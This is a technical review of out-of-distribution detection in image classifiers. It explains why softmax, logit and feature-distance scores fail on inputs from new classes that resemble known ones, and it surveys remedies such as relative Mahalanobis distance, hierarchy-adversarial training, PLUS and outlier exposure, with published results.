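The classifier estimates the last two factors and assumes that the first, the probability that the input belongs to a known class, is 100%. A detector needs an estimate of that first factor. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the other two as a substitute, which works only if the label is usually uncertain when it is also uncertain whether the input belongs to a known class.

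Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty are fundamentally different. A classifier can have low confidence in its label for an image from a known class, and it can assign a label with high confidence to an image from a class it has never seen.

Li and colleagues studied uncertainty on known images using ImageNet photographs that fit several labels, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. Earlier researchers had asked people to mark every label that applied. All five networks that Li and colleagues tested had much higher label uncertainty on these photographs than on other known images, although the networks had learned the classes in them. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000 known ones,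 with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Li and colleagues tested how often 14 networks confidently label images from unseen classes, using three test sets. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of images from known classes, maximum softmax probability (MSP) wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of the unseen images (the FPR95).

They conclude that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for the task, and that small changes to the score can't fix this. They argue convincingly that MSP comes with no guarantee, but label doubt is still useful evidence in many cases. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports AUROCs from 75% to 99% for softmax confidence across data sets and networks, and treats this as a surprising result that needs explaining. Label doubt is weakest as evidence for a near input, because the input does belong to a known parent and its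 closest sibling may be obvious, which leaves little doubt about the label.

### Confident errors on distant inputs

A high p(dog) can't be the whole explanation, because detectors also fail to reject some far inputs. The Textures collection, a far set for ImageNet, includes a class called "Striped". Li and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 was about as confident on these pictures as on known images, and every logit-based score they tried was close to chance at telling the two apart. ImageNet's known classes include zebras and tigers, so stripes may be a familiar feature.

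Kim and colleagues had similar trouble with textures. Their classifier concentrated its probability on a single known class, "forest", instead of spreading it over many classes as it did for other far inputs.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it photographs of dogs, which are distant inputs with little in common with either class. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Such a network only needs features that separate cars from trucks, and a dog's features can place it well to one side of the boundary between them.

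Distance from the training data doesn't by itself lower confidence. If the final layer has no constant terms, multiplying all the features by ten multiplies all the logits by ten. The airplane's logits of 2, 1.5, 1 and 1.5 become 20, 15, 10 and 15, and its MSP, which is the probability of husky, rises from 39% to 99% even though the input is now further from the training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a decade of warnings about softmax confidence, several of which concern inputs far from the training data. In 2015, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* found that a threshold on softmax probability helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem of "fooling" images, which people can't recognise but networks label with high confidence.

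Dietterich and Guyer observed that most unfamiliar images have weaker features than known ones, which keeps their logits low. A distant input escapes detection when it happens to share strong features with one known class. This failure is much more common for images from a new class with a known parent, because they normally share such features with the known classes under that parent.

### Maximum logit, energy and ensembles

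Other scores use the same logits differently. The maximum logit ignores how the other classes compare. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z) over all classes, so it grows when any logit grows. (Some papers define energy with the opposite sign.) The table shows all three scores for the earlier examples:

| Photograph | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 99.3% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
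| Malamute | 96.9% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Breed between husky and beagle | 49.9% | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Airplane | 38.7% | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The maximum logit helps reject an input that has only weak features but matches one class better than the rest. For example, logits of 4, −1, −4 and −5 give the same MSP as the husky, 99.3%, but a maximum logit of only 4. The maximum logit doesn't help with the malamute. In the bell-curve example, only the husky logit varies, so the maximum logit ranks the photographs almost exactly as MSP does and the AUROC stays at 76%.

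For the breed between husky and beagle, the maximum logit and the energy score both do worse than MSP. The maximum logit uses only the largest logit, so it doesn't reflect the tie between the two classes. Under the energy score, resembling a second known dog makes the breed look more familiar, so its score is closer to the real husky's than the malamute's is.

Published comparisons show the same pattern. Dietterich and Guyer used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known ones and found that switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the AUROC from 78.5% to 81.8% on an easy set of unseen classes, but only from 71.8% to 73.2% on a hard set. With ResNet-50, Li and colleagues found that the switch lowered FPR95 from 66% to 54% on Textures but raised it from 77% to 80% on ImageNet-OOD, which they regard as a near set. The maximum logit did better than MSP on Textures for all 14 of their networks,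 but worse on ImageNet-OOD for most of them. One exception was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, where the switch lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD from 56% to 45%.

The energy score isn't reliably better than MSP on far inputs either. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), its AUROC on photographs of house numbers was 88.9%, against 89.0% for MSP.

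Averaging the predictions of an ensemble helps when its networks disagree about an unfamiliar input. But if one network mistakes a malamute for a husky, the others probably will too. Kim and colleagues' five-network ensemble raised MSP's AUROC on near inputs from 72.2% to 75.5% in the small-photograph test and from 77.5% to 79.1% in the ImageNet test. In the first test, the softmax outputs for near classes hardly changed, and the improvement came from higher confidence on known images, which the ensemble also labelled more accurately. The gain was similarly small for Lang and colleagues' birds and insects.

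Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from ensembles unless the member networks learn different features. Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that disagreement between networks reflects uncertainty about which model best fits the known classes. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grows, no matter how many classes remain unseen. They showed this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that used a probability distribution over its final-layer weights instead of a single set of weights. As they added training images of these three classes, the distribution narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting unseen classes.

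## Why does distance in feature space miss them too?

Softmax confidence depends only on how the known classes compare with one another. A distance score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training pictures, which is closer to what a detector needs. If a classifier labels an airplane "husky", the airplane's features may still be far from those of any husky, and the detector can reject it. It can reject a malamute this way only if the network gives malamutes features that are far from those of huskies.

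### Two distance scores

The Mahalanobis score comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). To set it up, one runs the training pictures through the network and records their features, usually the last ones before the logits. From these one computes the mean of each class, μ_c, and a single covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. For an input with features f, the squared distance to class c is

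D_c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The score is −D_c for the nearest class, so it is high for familiar inputs.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a difference count for less in directions where the features normally vary more. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input two units from the husky mean has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1 if it differs in the first direction and (2/0.5)² = 16 if it differs in the second. If each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance Σ, the score ranks inputs by their density under the class that fits them best.

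*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the assumption about the shape of the clouds. It scales every feature vector to length one, u = f / ‖f‖, and stores the results for all the training pictures. The score of a new input is

−r_k = −‖u − u_(k)‖

where u_(k) is the k-th closest stored vector. A high score means that at least k training pictures have similar features.

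Both scores should help with some of the confident errors on distant inputs. Multiplying an airplane's features by ten can raise its softmax confidence to 99%, but it also moves the features far from every class mean, so the Mahalanobis score falls. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't change, because scaling the features to length one cancels the multiplication. But distance methods assume that OOD inputs lie relatively far from the known data, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, and that assumption is doubtful for a malamute.

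Shin and Kim's ImageNet results show the difference. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with near inputs before the slash and far inputs after it:

| Network | MSP | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 68.6 / 90.3 | 55.4 / 74.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 73.9 / 90.7 | 79.0 / 92.7 |
| Swin-T | 76.8 / 86.3 | 71.4 / 89.2 | 75.2 / 91.5 |

On far inputs, the nearest-neighbour score beats MSP on all three networks, by 3 to 5 points. On near inputs, it is clearly worse than MSP on two networks and about level on the third. The Mahalanobis score beats MSP on near inputs only on ViT-B/16. Its very poor results on ResNet-50 come largely from differences in the length of the feature vectors. Scaling the vectors to length one raises its AUROC there to 95.1% on far inputs and 74.7% on near inputs, though the near result is still below MSP's.

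### Features that the network never learned

Li and colleagues distinguish two reasons why distance scores fail. Either the network never learned features that set the new class apart, or it learned them but the distance gives them too little weight.

To demonstrate the first, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs, which are near inputs if cats and dogs share the parent "animal". The Mahalanobis AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. When they plotted the features in two dimensions, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Fur alone is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network could classify its training classes without learning how cats differ from dogs. Logit scores are computed from the same features, so they have the same problem.

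A network trained on 1,000 classes has to learn much finer distinctions. To estimate how much it still misses, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses the network's features to separate known pictures from OOD ones. They trained one for each pair of network and OOD set and tested it on held-out pictures. A real detector has no OOD pictures to train on, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any detector using the same features could reach. They call the gap between that AUROC and 100% the irreducible error.

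On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. On ImageNet-OOD, its shortfall was above 5 points even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest network tested, which means it put more than one in 20 pairs of pictures in the wrong order.

### How firm is the oracle's limit?

A linear classifier's boundary in feature space is always flat, while both distance scores can produce curved ones. Suppose there is only one feature, with one known class clustered around −3, an equally common one around +3, and the new class around 0. A linear score can only rise or fall steadily with the feature. Either way, it ranks half of the known inputs on the wrong side of the new class, and the AUROC is 50%. The distance to the nearest class mean separates the same inputs almost perfectly.

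This is probably less of a problem with hundreds or thousands of features, because a linear classifier has many more directions to choose from. But the oracle also learns from a limited number of pictures and may miss the best linear boundary. Both effects make it underestimate what is possible, so its AUROC only estimates the limit. That estimate also applies only to the last layer, and earlier layers may contain details that the last one has lost.

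In practice, existing detectors don't come close enough for this to matter much. Li and colleagues compared the oracle with the best of six scores (MSP, maximum logit, energy, ViM, Mahalanobis distance and a variant of it) on 12 networks, and the oracle consistently did better. The six scores work without OOD images, which explains some of its lead.

### Useful features lost among irrelevant ones

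A distance adds up differences over all the features, including those in which the new class looks ordinary. Suppose the features of a known class vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a new class differs in only one of them, by 4. If the distance uses that feature alone, the AUROC is 99.5%. Adding 99 uninformative features lowers it to about 77%, and adding 499 lowers it to about 64%. Each extra feature adds random variation to the sum, which makes the one informative difference harder to detect.

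Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the OOD pictures to choose the relevant directions. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the known and OOD features together. They then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four ImageNet networks. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. The features of those two networks therefore contained much of the information needed to separate known from OOD pictures, but the Mahalanobis distance over all directions did not use it well.

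An operator can't copy this procedure, because it requires the inputs that the detector is supposed to find. Directions chosen for one OOD set also don't carry over to others. On the transformer ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

### Subtracting the background

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the irrelevant directions using only known pictures. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. They call this a near test because the two sets have similar kinds of classes, but they don't use a taxonomy to define nearness.

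They first split the Mahalanobis distance into a contribution from each direction, ordering the directions by how much the known features vary along them. In the first 120 directions, OOD pictures were clearly further from the known classes than known pictures were. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances, but these directions still contributed a large part of the total.

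Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance that ignores the class labels:

relative D_c = D_c − D_0

D_0 uses the same formula as D_c, but with the mean and covariance of all the training pictures together. Along a direction where the known classes don't differ, the two distances are nearly equal, so subtracting D_0 from D_c leaves almost nothing. Where the classes do differ, the overall variance is larger than the variance within a class, so D_0 is smaller and most of D_c remains. For example, if a direction has a variance of 1 within each class and 10 overall, an input four units from its class mean and five from the overall mean adds 16 to D_c and only 2.5 to D_0, a difference of 13.5.

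In the CIFAR test, this raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. In a simulation where the new class differed in a single feature, the AUROC rose from 83% to 100%. But MSP, the simplest baseline, scored 80.1% in the CIFAR test, so the fix mostly brought the Mahalanobis score up to that level.

The gain also depends on how the network was trained. With a pre-trained language model that had not yet been trained to sort requests by intent, relative distance raised the AUROC on CLINC150 from 75.5% to 92.0%. After that training, ordinary distance scored 97.9% and relative distance 97.6%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training removes most of the irrelevant features.

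The genomics test was an exception. The ordinary distance got worse as a network trained from scratch improved at its main task. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, classification accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the ordinary distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative distance's AUROC rose with accuracy and ended at 69.0%.

Subtracting D_0 relies on the assumption that new classes differ from known ones in the same ways that known classes differ from each other. This is reasonable for a dog breed but riskier for a close-up of fabric. Shin and Kim's figures for ResNet-50 fit this. With features scaled to length one, switching to relative distance raised the near AUROC only from 74.7% to 75.8% and lowered the far AUROC from 95.1% to 85.2%. Most of the far loss came from the Textures dataset.

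Without the scaling, relative distance raises the near AUROC from 55.4% to 76.7% on ResNet-50, but adds only 1 point on ViT-B/16 and 3 on Swin-T. Li and colleagues likewise found that it helped on ResNets but did little or nothing for vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD. Using the OOD pictures to choose directions did better on every network, which suggests that the covariance of known features doesn't contain enough information to identify the relevant directions.

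### Familiar directions and familiar paths

Two papers from 2026 describe in more detail what near inputs share with known ones. Shin and Kim's account resembles the familiarity hypothesis but is specific to each class. They argue that each class has characteristic directions in feature space, and that near inputs activate the directions of their predicted class much as known inputs do, while far inputs mostly do not. Their method, PLUS, looks for smaller deviations within those directions.

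They don't test this explanation of the gap by directly comparing activations, but their measurements on known classes support it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites features as a combination of a few active units, and listed the 16 most active units for each ImageNet class. On all three main networks, a class shared an average of six or seven of its 16 units with the most similar other class, but at most about one with a random class. The 118 dog breeds shared units at 2.7 to 8.9 times the rate of a random group of 118 classes. An unseen breed would presumably share these units too.

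De la Jara and colleagues examined the layers before the last one. A network processes an image in a series of blocks, and two images can reach similar final features by different paths. For each known class, they computed the mean features after each block to get a typical path. They then trained a small network to take an image's deviation from this path after one block and predict its deviation after the next. A large prediction error indicates that the image took an unusual path.

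They combined these errors with four distance scores, giving weight only to the part of the error that the distance score didn't already predict. The table shows the average FPR95, in percent, over 152 combinations of network and benchmark, before and after they added the errors.

| Distance score | Near inputs | Far inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length one | 42.9 → 40.8 | 24.8 → 19.2 |
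| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6 → 38.0 | 24.1 → 13.7 |
| Mahalanobis on several layers | 46.2 → 45.5 | 22.4 → 18.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.9 → 46.6 | 29.2 → 18.5 |

All four scores improved more on far inputs, even though these had less room for improvement. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that a near input that the network confidently assigns to a plausible known class tends to follow that class's usual path. They infer this from the improvements in the table, and a direct comparison of the paths would be stronger evidence. Most of the scores also improved on near inputs, so the last layer does discard some useful evidence. But the path contains only what the layers register, so following an image through all of them won't reveal the shape of a malamute's muzzle if no layer registers it.

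### The best possible score for two bell curves

Even an ideal detector makes mistakes when known and new inputs overlap in the features it uses. In the simplest case, there is one feature, x, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. The mean is 0 for known inputs and d for new ones, where d is positive. If we know where the new class lies, the best score is the density of known inputs at x divided by the density of new ones. This ratio falls as x rises, so the best rule treats lower values of x as more familiar.

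The AUROC is then the probability that a random new input has a higher x than a random known one. The difference between the two has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

best AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. A detector that doesn't use the position of the new class can only measure the distance from the known mean, on either side, and does worse:

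| d | Best AUROC | FPR95 of the best score | AUROC of distance from the known mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 87% | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% | 97% |

In the earlier example, husky logits were around 9 and malamute logits around 7.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so d = 1. At that distance, no score computed from this feature alone can have an AUROC above 76%, and improving on that would require a new feature that separates the breeds better.

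The last column shows a second disadvantage, which is largest in relative terms when the classes are close. Li and colleagues use the case d = 2 to argue that a perfect model of the known data needn't be the best detector. A bell curve centred on 0 describes the known inputs exactly and gives an AUROC of 86%. Moving the centre far to the left makes the curve fit them very badly but raises the AUROC to 92%, because distance from the centre then increases steadily with x. If the new class were at −2 instead, the same move would lower the AUROC to 8%.

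They found a similar conflict in real features. They started with the Mahalanobis model of ResNet-50's ImageNet features and gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The model fitted known images less and less well, while its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose throughout.

### What the learnability theorems prove

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm can be guaranteed to work when its training data contain only known classes. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), covers both error rates and AUROC. Each problem is a pair of distributions, one for known inputs and one for OOD inputs. Detection is learnable over a collection of such pairs if one algorithm, given enough known examples, gets as close as we like to the best achievable result on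 every pair.

Fang and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists if the collection contains every possible pair, including those that overlap. The bell curves show why. Suppose the new class could be at either +1 or −1. The training data contain only known inputs, so they are the same in both cases. A score designed for the class's actual position reaches 76%, but no single score can average more than 64% over the two positions, however much training data there is.

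Detection can also be unlearnable when the classes don't overlap. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection of non-overlapping classes is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are so many possible photographs that the guarantee means little in practice.

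Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and add several positive ones. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a number of training examples fixed in advance is enough for every pair, from a weaker non-uniform kind, where the number can depend on the pair. In all the cases below, known and new inputs occupy regions that don't overlap:

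| Further assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | If the known region has a known maximum size |
| A smooth density for known or new inputs | Yes | If the known region has a known maximum size |
| A convex known region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| A convex known region and a density for known inputs | Yes | No |

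Without a further assumption, a new class could fill a gap between known examples that is too small to detect from the training data. An algorithm that rejects new classes in every such gap must also reject a large share of the known inputs. If a fraction α of all inputs are OOD, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) on every pair of known and OOD distributions. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, barely below the 10% error from accepting every input.

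When the width of the gap is known, a simple rule is to accept any input that lies within τ of a training example. This is essentially the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. The rule never accepts a new input, and it rejects fewer known ones as the examples fill the known region.

Garov and Chaudhuri use "near" for problems without a guaranteed gap. A smooth density (technically, a Hölder-continuous one with known constants) helps here because it must rise gradually from zero at the edge of its region, so few inputs lie close to the border. The convexity assumption is less useful for dog breeds. A convex region contains every point on a straight line between two known inputs, so an unseen breed whose features fall between those of huskies and beagles would count as known.

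These results apply to whole collections of problems. A "no" means that every algorithm fails on some pair in the collection, but an algorithm may still do well on a particular pair, such as huskies and malamutes. The "yes" results for a gap or a smooth density require constants such as τ, which nobody knows for photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri's definition of learnable takes the share of OOD inputs as given and only requires the algorithm to approach the best achievable result, so detection can count as learnable even when the classes overlap and that result is poor.

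Whether two classes overlap also depends on whether one compares the images or the network's features. People can tell nearly all photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, so the photographs hardly overlap. But in the network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. A detector that uses only those features has little information for telling dogs from cats, even though the photographs contain enough.

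## What narrows the gap?

A detector can get better at rejecting near inputs if the network learns features that separate new classes from their known relatives, or if the score makes better use of the features the network already has. Researchers have tried both, and their methods typically add a few points of AUROC on near inputs. Some of these methods help just as much on far inputs, so the gap stays about the same.

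### Finer labels

A network learns mainly the details its labels require, so finer labels should give a detector more detail to use, even if nobody needs the finer classes.

Lang and colleagues tested this on their bird photographs by training separate networks on species, genera, families and orders. Unseen birds at four hops belong to an unseen order, so order labels should be enough to identify them as new. The network trained on orders had an AUROC of 73.2% on these birds, but networks trained on finer labels did better, and species labels worked best. The same was true at three hops, where the network trained on families scored 77.4%, and at two hops, where the one trained on genera scored 76.0%.

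The species network was also better at classifying orders. The network trained on orders had an average accuracy of 75.5% per order, and the species network's accuracy was higher when its answers were converted into orders.

This remedy is unavailable at one hop, where it would be most useful, because the collection has no labels finer than species to train on. Labels for subspecies or plumage might help, but an expert who can tell these apart would have to supply them.

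### Training against the taxonomy

A network trained on species can still rely on features that a whole genus shares, and an unseen species of that genus will have those features too. Lang and colleagues tried to discourage this with hierarchy-adversarial training. They gave the network an extra output layer, or head, for each rank above species, and trained it with the loss

L = L_species − λ × (L_genus + L_family + L_order + …)

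Each term on the right is a cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that a head gives to the correct answer. The coarser heads learn to name the right genus, family and so on, but the encoder learns features that make those heads fail while the species head succeeds. To train the heads and encoder in one run, the method reverses the sign of the coarser heads' corrections before they reach the encoder. The weight λ starts at zero and grows to 0.25.

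Suppose the species head gives a husky photograph 80% for "husky" and a parent head gives it 90% for "dog". With λ at 0.25, the encoder's loss is 0.223 − 0.25 × 0.105 = 0.197. If the features change so that they no longer distinguish dogs from cats, the parent head gives each 50% and the loss falls to 0.223 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.050, although the network is no better at recognising huskies.

As a comparison, Lang and colleagues also tried hierarchy-supportive training, which adds the coarser losses instead of subtracting them. The table shows the one-hop AUROC of the maximum logit, in percent, averaged over five networks:

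| Training | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Hierarchy-supportive | 69.3 | 76.6 |
| Hierarchy-adversarial | 69.9 | 76.6 |

Oddly, two opposite treatments help by about the same amount. Their results for birds differ by 0.6 points, which is close to the variation between training runs, so these figures alone are weak evidence that removing the hierarchy caused the gain.

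Other results favour the adversarial version more clearly. It moved the average features of unseen one-hop birds away from those of their closest known relatives, while the supportive version moved them closer. Its AUPR for birds, which averages a detector's precision over different cut-offs, was also higher, at 69.1% against 65.9%. With ensembles of five networks, its AUROC for birds was 72.7%, compared with 71.1% for supportive training and 70.1% for species labels only.

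Adversarial training consistently made detection worse at larger hop distances, where supportive training could improve it. This is probably because the features birds share are also the ones that distinguish a squirrel from a bird. Adversarial training therefore narrows the gap partly by making distant inputs harder to reject.

It also requires a taxonomy and a new training run, and it doesn't improve every score. For insects, it raised the ensemble's AUROC from 72.6% to 76.4% with the nearest-neighbour score but lowered it from 74.6% to 72.0% with the disagreement score. Increasing the weight λ improves detection but reduces accuracy on known species, and beyond some point detection gets worse too. An operator with no unseen species to tune on can't find the best value, so Lang and colleagues suggest a small one that leaves accuracy on known species intact.

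### More accurate classifiers

Vaze and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at detecting new ones. They found that with a well-trained network, a score as simple as the maximum logit could match methods designed specifically for the task. This result was attractive because it meant that ordinary progress in classification would also improve detection.

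In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how far this holds. They also built the food-sorting benchmark described earlier. Earlier studies had often compared networks of different designs and sizes, which could affect both accuracy and detection. Krumpl and colleagues instead took 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet with different methods, and tested each with 21 detectors on eight OOD test sets.

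Their results help explain why accuracy matters for some scores. MSP's AUROC averaged 90.7% when the network had labelled the known pictures correctly, but only 67.7% when it had mislabelled them. The overall AUROC is an average of the two, weighted by accuracy. If nothing else changed, ten extra points of accuracy would add about 0.1 × 23 = 2.3 points of AUROC. For GRAM, which checks how features vary together, both figures were 89.7%, so accuracy should make almost no difference.

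In practice, other things change along with accuracy. AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38), and fell slightly above that level (−0.08). The rise may not be due to accuracy alone, because most of the less accurate networks had been through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered pictures and may itself have affected detection.

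Differences between individual networks were much larger than the weak correlation suggests. These are averages over all the detectors and test sets, in percent:

| Training method | Accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 42.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 40.8 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 58.9 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 62.9 |

AugMix trains on distorted versions of each picture, and CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another and mixes their labels. TorchVision 2 combines several such techniques. Krumpl and colleagues found that CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the features and narrow the range of top logits, so known and unknown pictures overlap more. Switching from the original training method to TorchVision 2 raises accuracy by almost five points, but the average detector then accepts about 50% more OOD inputs.

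The rise and fall appeared on both near and far test sets, with less variation between networks and detectors on the near ones. Across all results, the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC. That share rose to 33% without the near sets, because nearly every pairing performs poorly on near inputs. A better pairing therefore helps mainly with distant inputs. For heavily augmented networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, which were more stable than those that depend on particular activation patterns.

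### A score within the predicted class

Shin and Kim leave the network alone and add PLUS to whichever detector is already in use. PLUS measures small deviations within the directions typical of the predicted class, in five steps:

1. Scale the last-layer features of the training pictures to length one, and train a sparse autoencoder on them. It has 6,144 units, each with its own direction in feature space, and describes each picture using at most 32 of them.
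2. For each class, find the 16 units with the highest average activity. This gives every picture of the class the same 16 directions. The units active in any single picture wouldn't do, because two pictures of the same class have few of them in common.
3. Replace the 16 directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space, so that overlaps between units don't distort distances.
4. Project training pictures of the class onto these directions, and compute their mean, μ_c, and covariance, Σ_c. At most 300 pictures per class are enough.
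5. For a new picture, take the class that the classifier predicts, project the features onto that class's directions to get q, and compute z = (q − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (q − μ_c).

The last step computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from before, but uses only 16 directions and a separate covariance for each class. Using fewer directions removes most of the irrelevant variation. With separate covariances, a deviation that would be ordinary for a beagle can count as large for a husky.

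To combine z with an existing score, Shin and Kim first orient that score so that higher means less familiar. They then express both in standard deviations from the mean for correctly classified known pictures, and add them with a fixed weight:

combined score = existing score + 0.5 × z

Suppose a malamute labelled "husky" is 0.3 standard deviations above the mean on the existing score, too little to stand out, but 4 above it on z. Its combined score is 2.3, while a real husky at 0.3 on both would get only 0.45.

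Shin and Kim tested PLUS with 18 detectors on seven networks, and the average near AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. The only drop on a single near set was 0.23 points, for one detector on NINCO. Here are some of their results, with AUROCs in percent and gaps in points:

| Detector and network | Near | Far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-50 | 76.0 → 79.3 | 85.2 → 89.6 | 9.2 → 10.3 |
| ViM, ResNet-50 | 72.0 → 77.4 | 92.6 → 94.8 | 20.6 → 17.4 |
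| ASH, ResNet-50 | 78.2 → 81.3 | 95.7 → 95.6 | 17.6 → 14.3 |
| MSP, ViT-B/16 | 73.5 → 78.1 | 86.0 → 88.4 | 12.5 → 10.3 |
| Mahalanobis (scaled features), ViT-B/16 | 79.9 → 81.1 | 93.3 → 92.3 | 13.4 → 11.2 |

For MSP on ResNet-50, rejection improves for both near and far inputs, but more for the far ones, so the gap widens. In the other rows, the gap narrows by two or three points.

The largest gains are less useful than they look. PLUS raised ASH on Swin-T from 46% to 71%, but the original detector was worse than guessing and not worth using. A fairer measure is the best near score on each network, which rose from 78.2% to 81.3% on ResNet-50, from 80.1% to 81.5% on ViT-B/16 and from 79.7% to 81.6% on Swin-T. At the usual threshold, the detectors still accept most near inputs. On ResNet-50, adding PLUS to MSP lowers the near FPR95 only from 65.7% to 63.4%, while the far FPR95 falls from 51.5%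 to 40.9%.

The losses on far inputs are small. Averaged over the three far sets, no detector on the three main networks lost more than about one point, and the largest drop on any single set was about 1.8 points. Most of the drops were on Textures. A close-up of fabric has no object in it, so it deviates little within the directions of its predicted class, and z adds noise to a detector that was already working well. A larger weight on z makes the drops larger, and on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T it improves results on near inputs only a little further.

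Both changes to the Mahalanobis distance seem necessary. When Shin and Kim replaced the 16 chosen directions with random ones, the gain on near inputs disappeared on all three main networks. When they kept the directions but gave all classes the same covariance, the gain almost disappeared on ResNet-50, though part of it remained on the other two. The autoencoder matters less. Choosing each class's directions by principal component analysis instead worked slightly better on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, but clearly worse on ResNet-50.

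PLUS also takes little compute. Training the autoencoder on Swin-T's features took under ten minutes on one graphics card, and computing z adds at most 0.2% to the time a typical network takes to process a picture. But z depends on the same last-layer features as the other scores, so it can't recover a detail that the network never learned.

### Training on outliers

If unfamiliar inputs cause trouble because the classifier never trained on any, an obvious response is to show it some. In outlier exposure, the training data include a second collection of pictures from outside the known classes, and the loss becomes

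L = (cross-entropy on known pictures) + α × (cross-entropy between the outputs for outliers and equal probabilities)

The second term trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when the input is an outlier. If the known classes are husky, beagle, tabby and lynx, the target for every outlier is 25% for each class.

Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using a varied set of other photographs as the outliers. Detection improved on most of the OOD test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network also became less accurate on known classes, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on known objects whose appearance had changed. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of pictures will also give lower confidence on a known object in an unusual setting, such as a husky in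 a snowstorm.

Another version adds an "unknown" class and trains the network to assign the outliers to it. Li and colleagues tested this with two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboard and porcupine, and used pictures of cups and skyscrapers for the unknown class. They then showed the network the remaining CIFAR-100 classes and compared its results with a language model's measure of how similar each class name was to the training classes.

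The unknown class worked well for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. All three animals are rodents, so hamsters and mice are near inputs in a tree with "rodent" as a parent class. The network had learned nothing from cups and skyscrapers about how a porcupine differs from other rodents.

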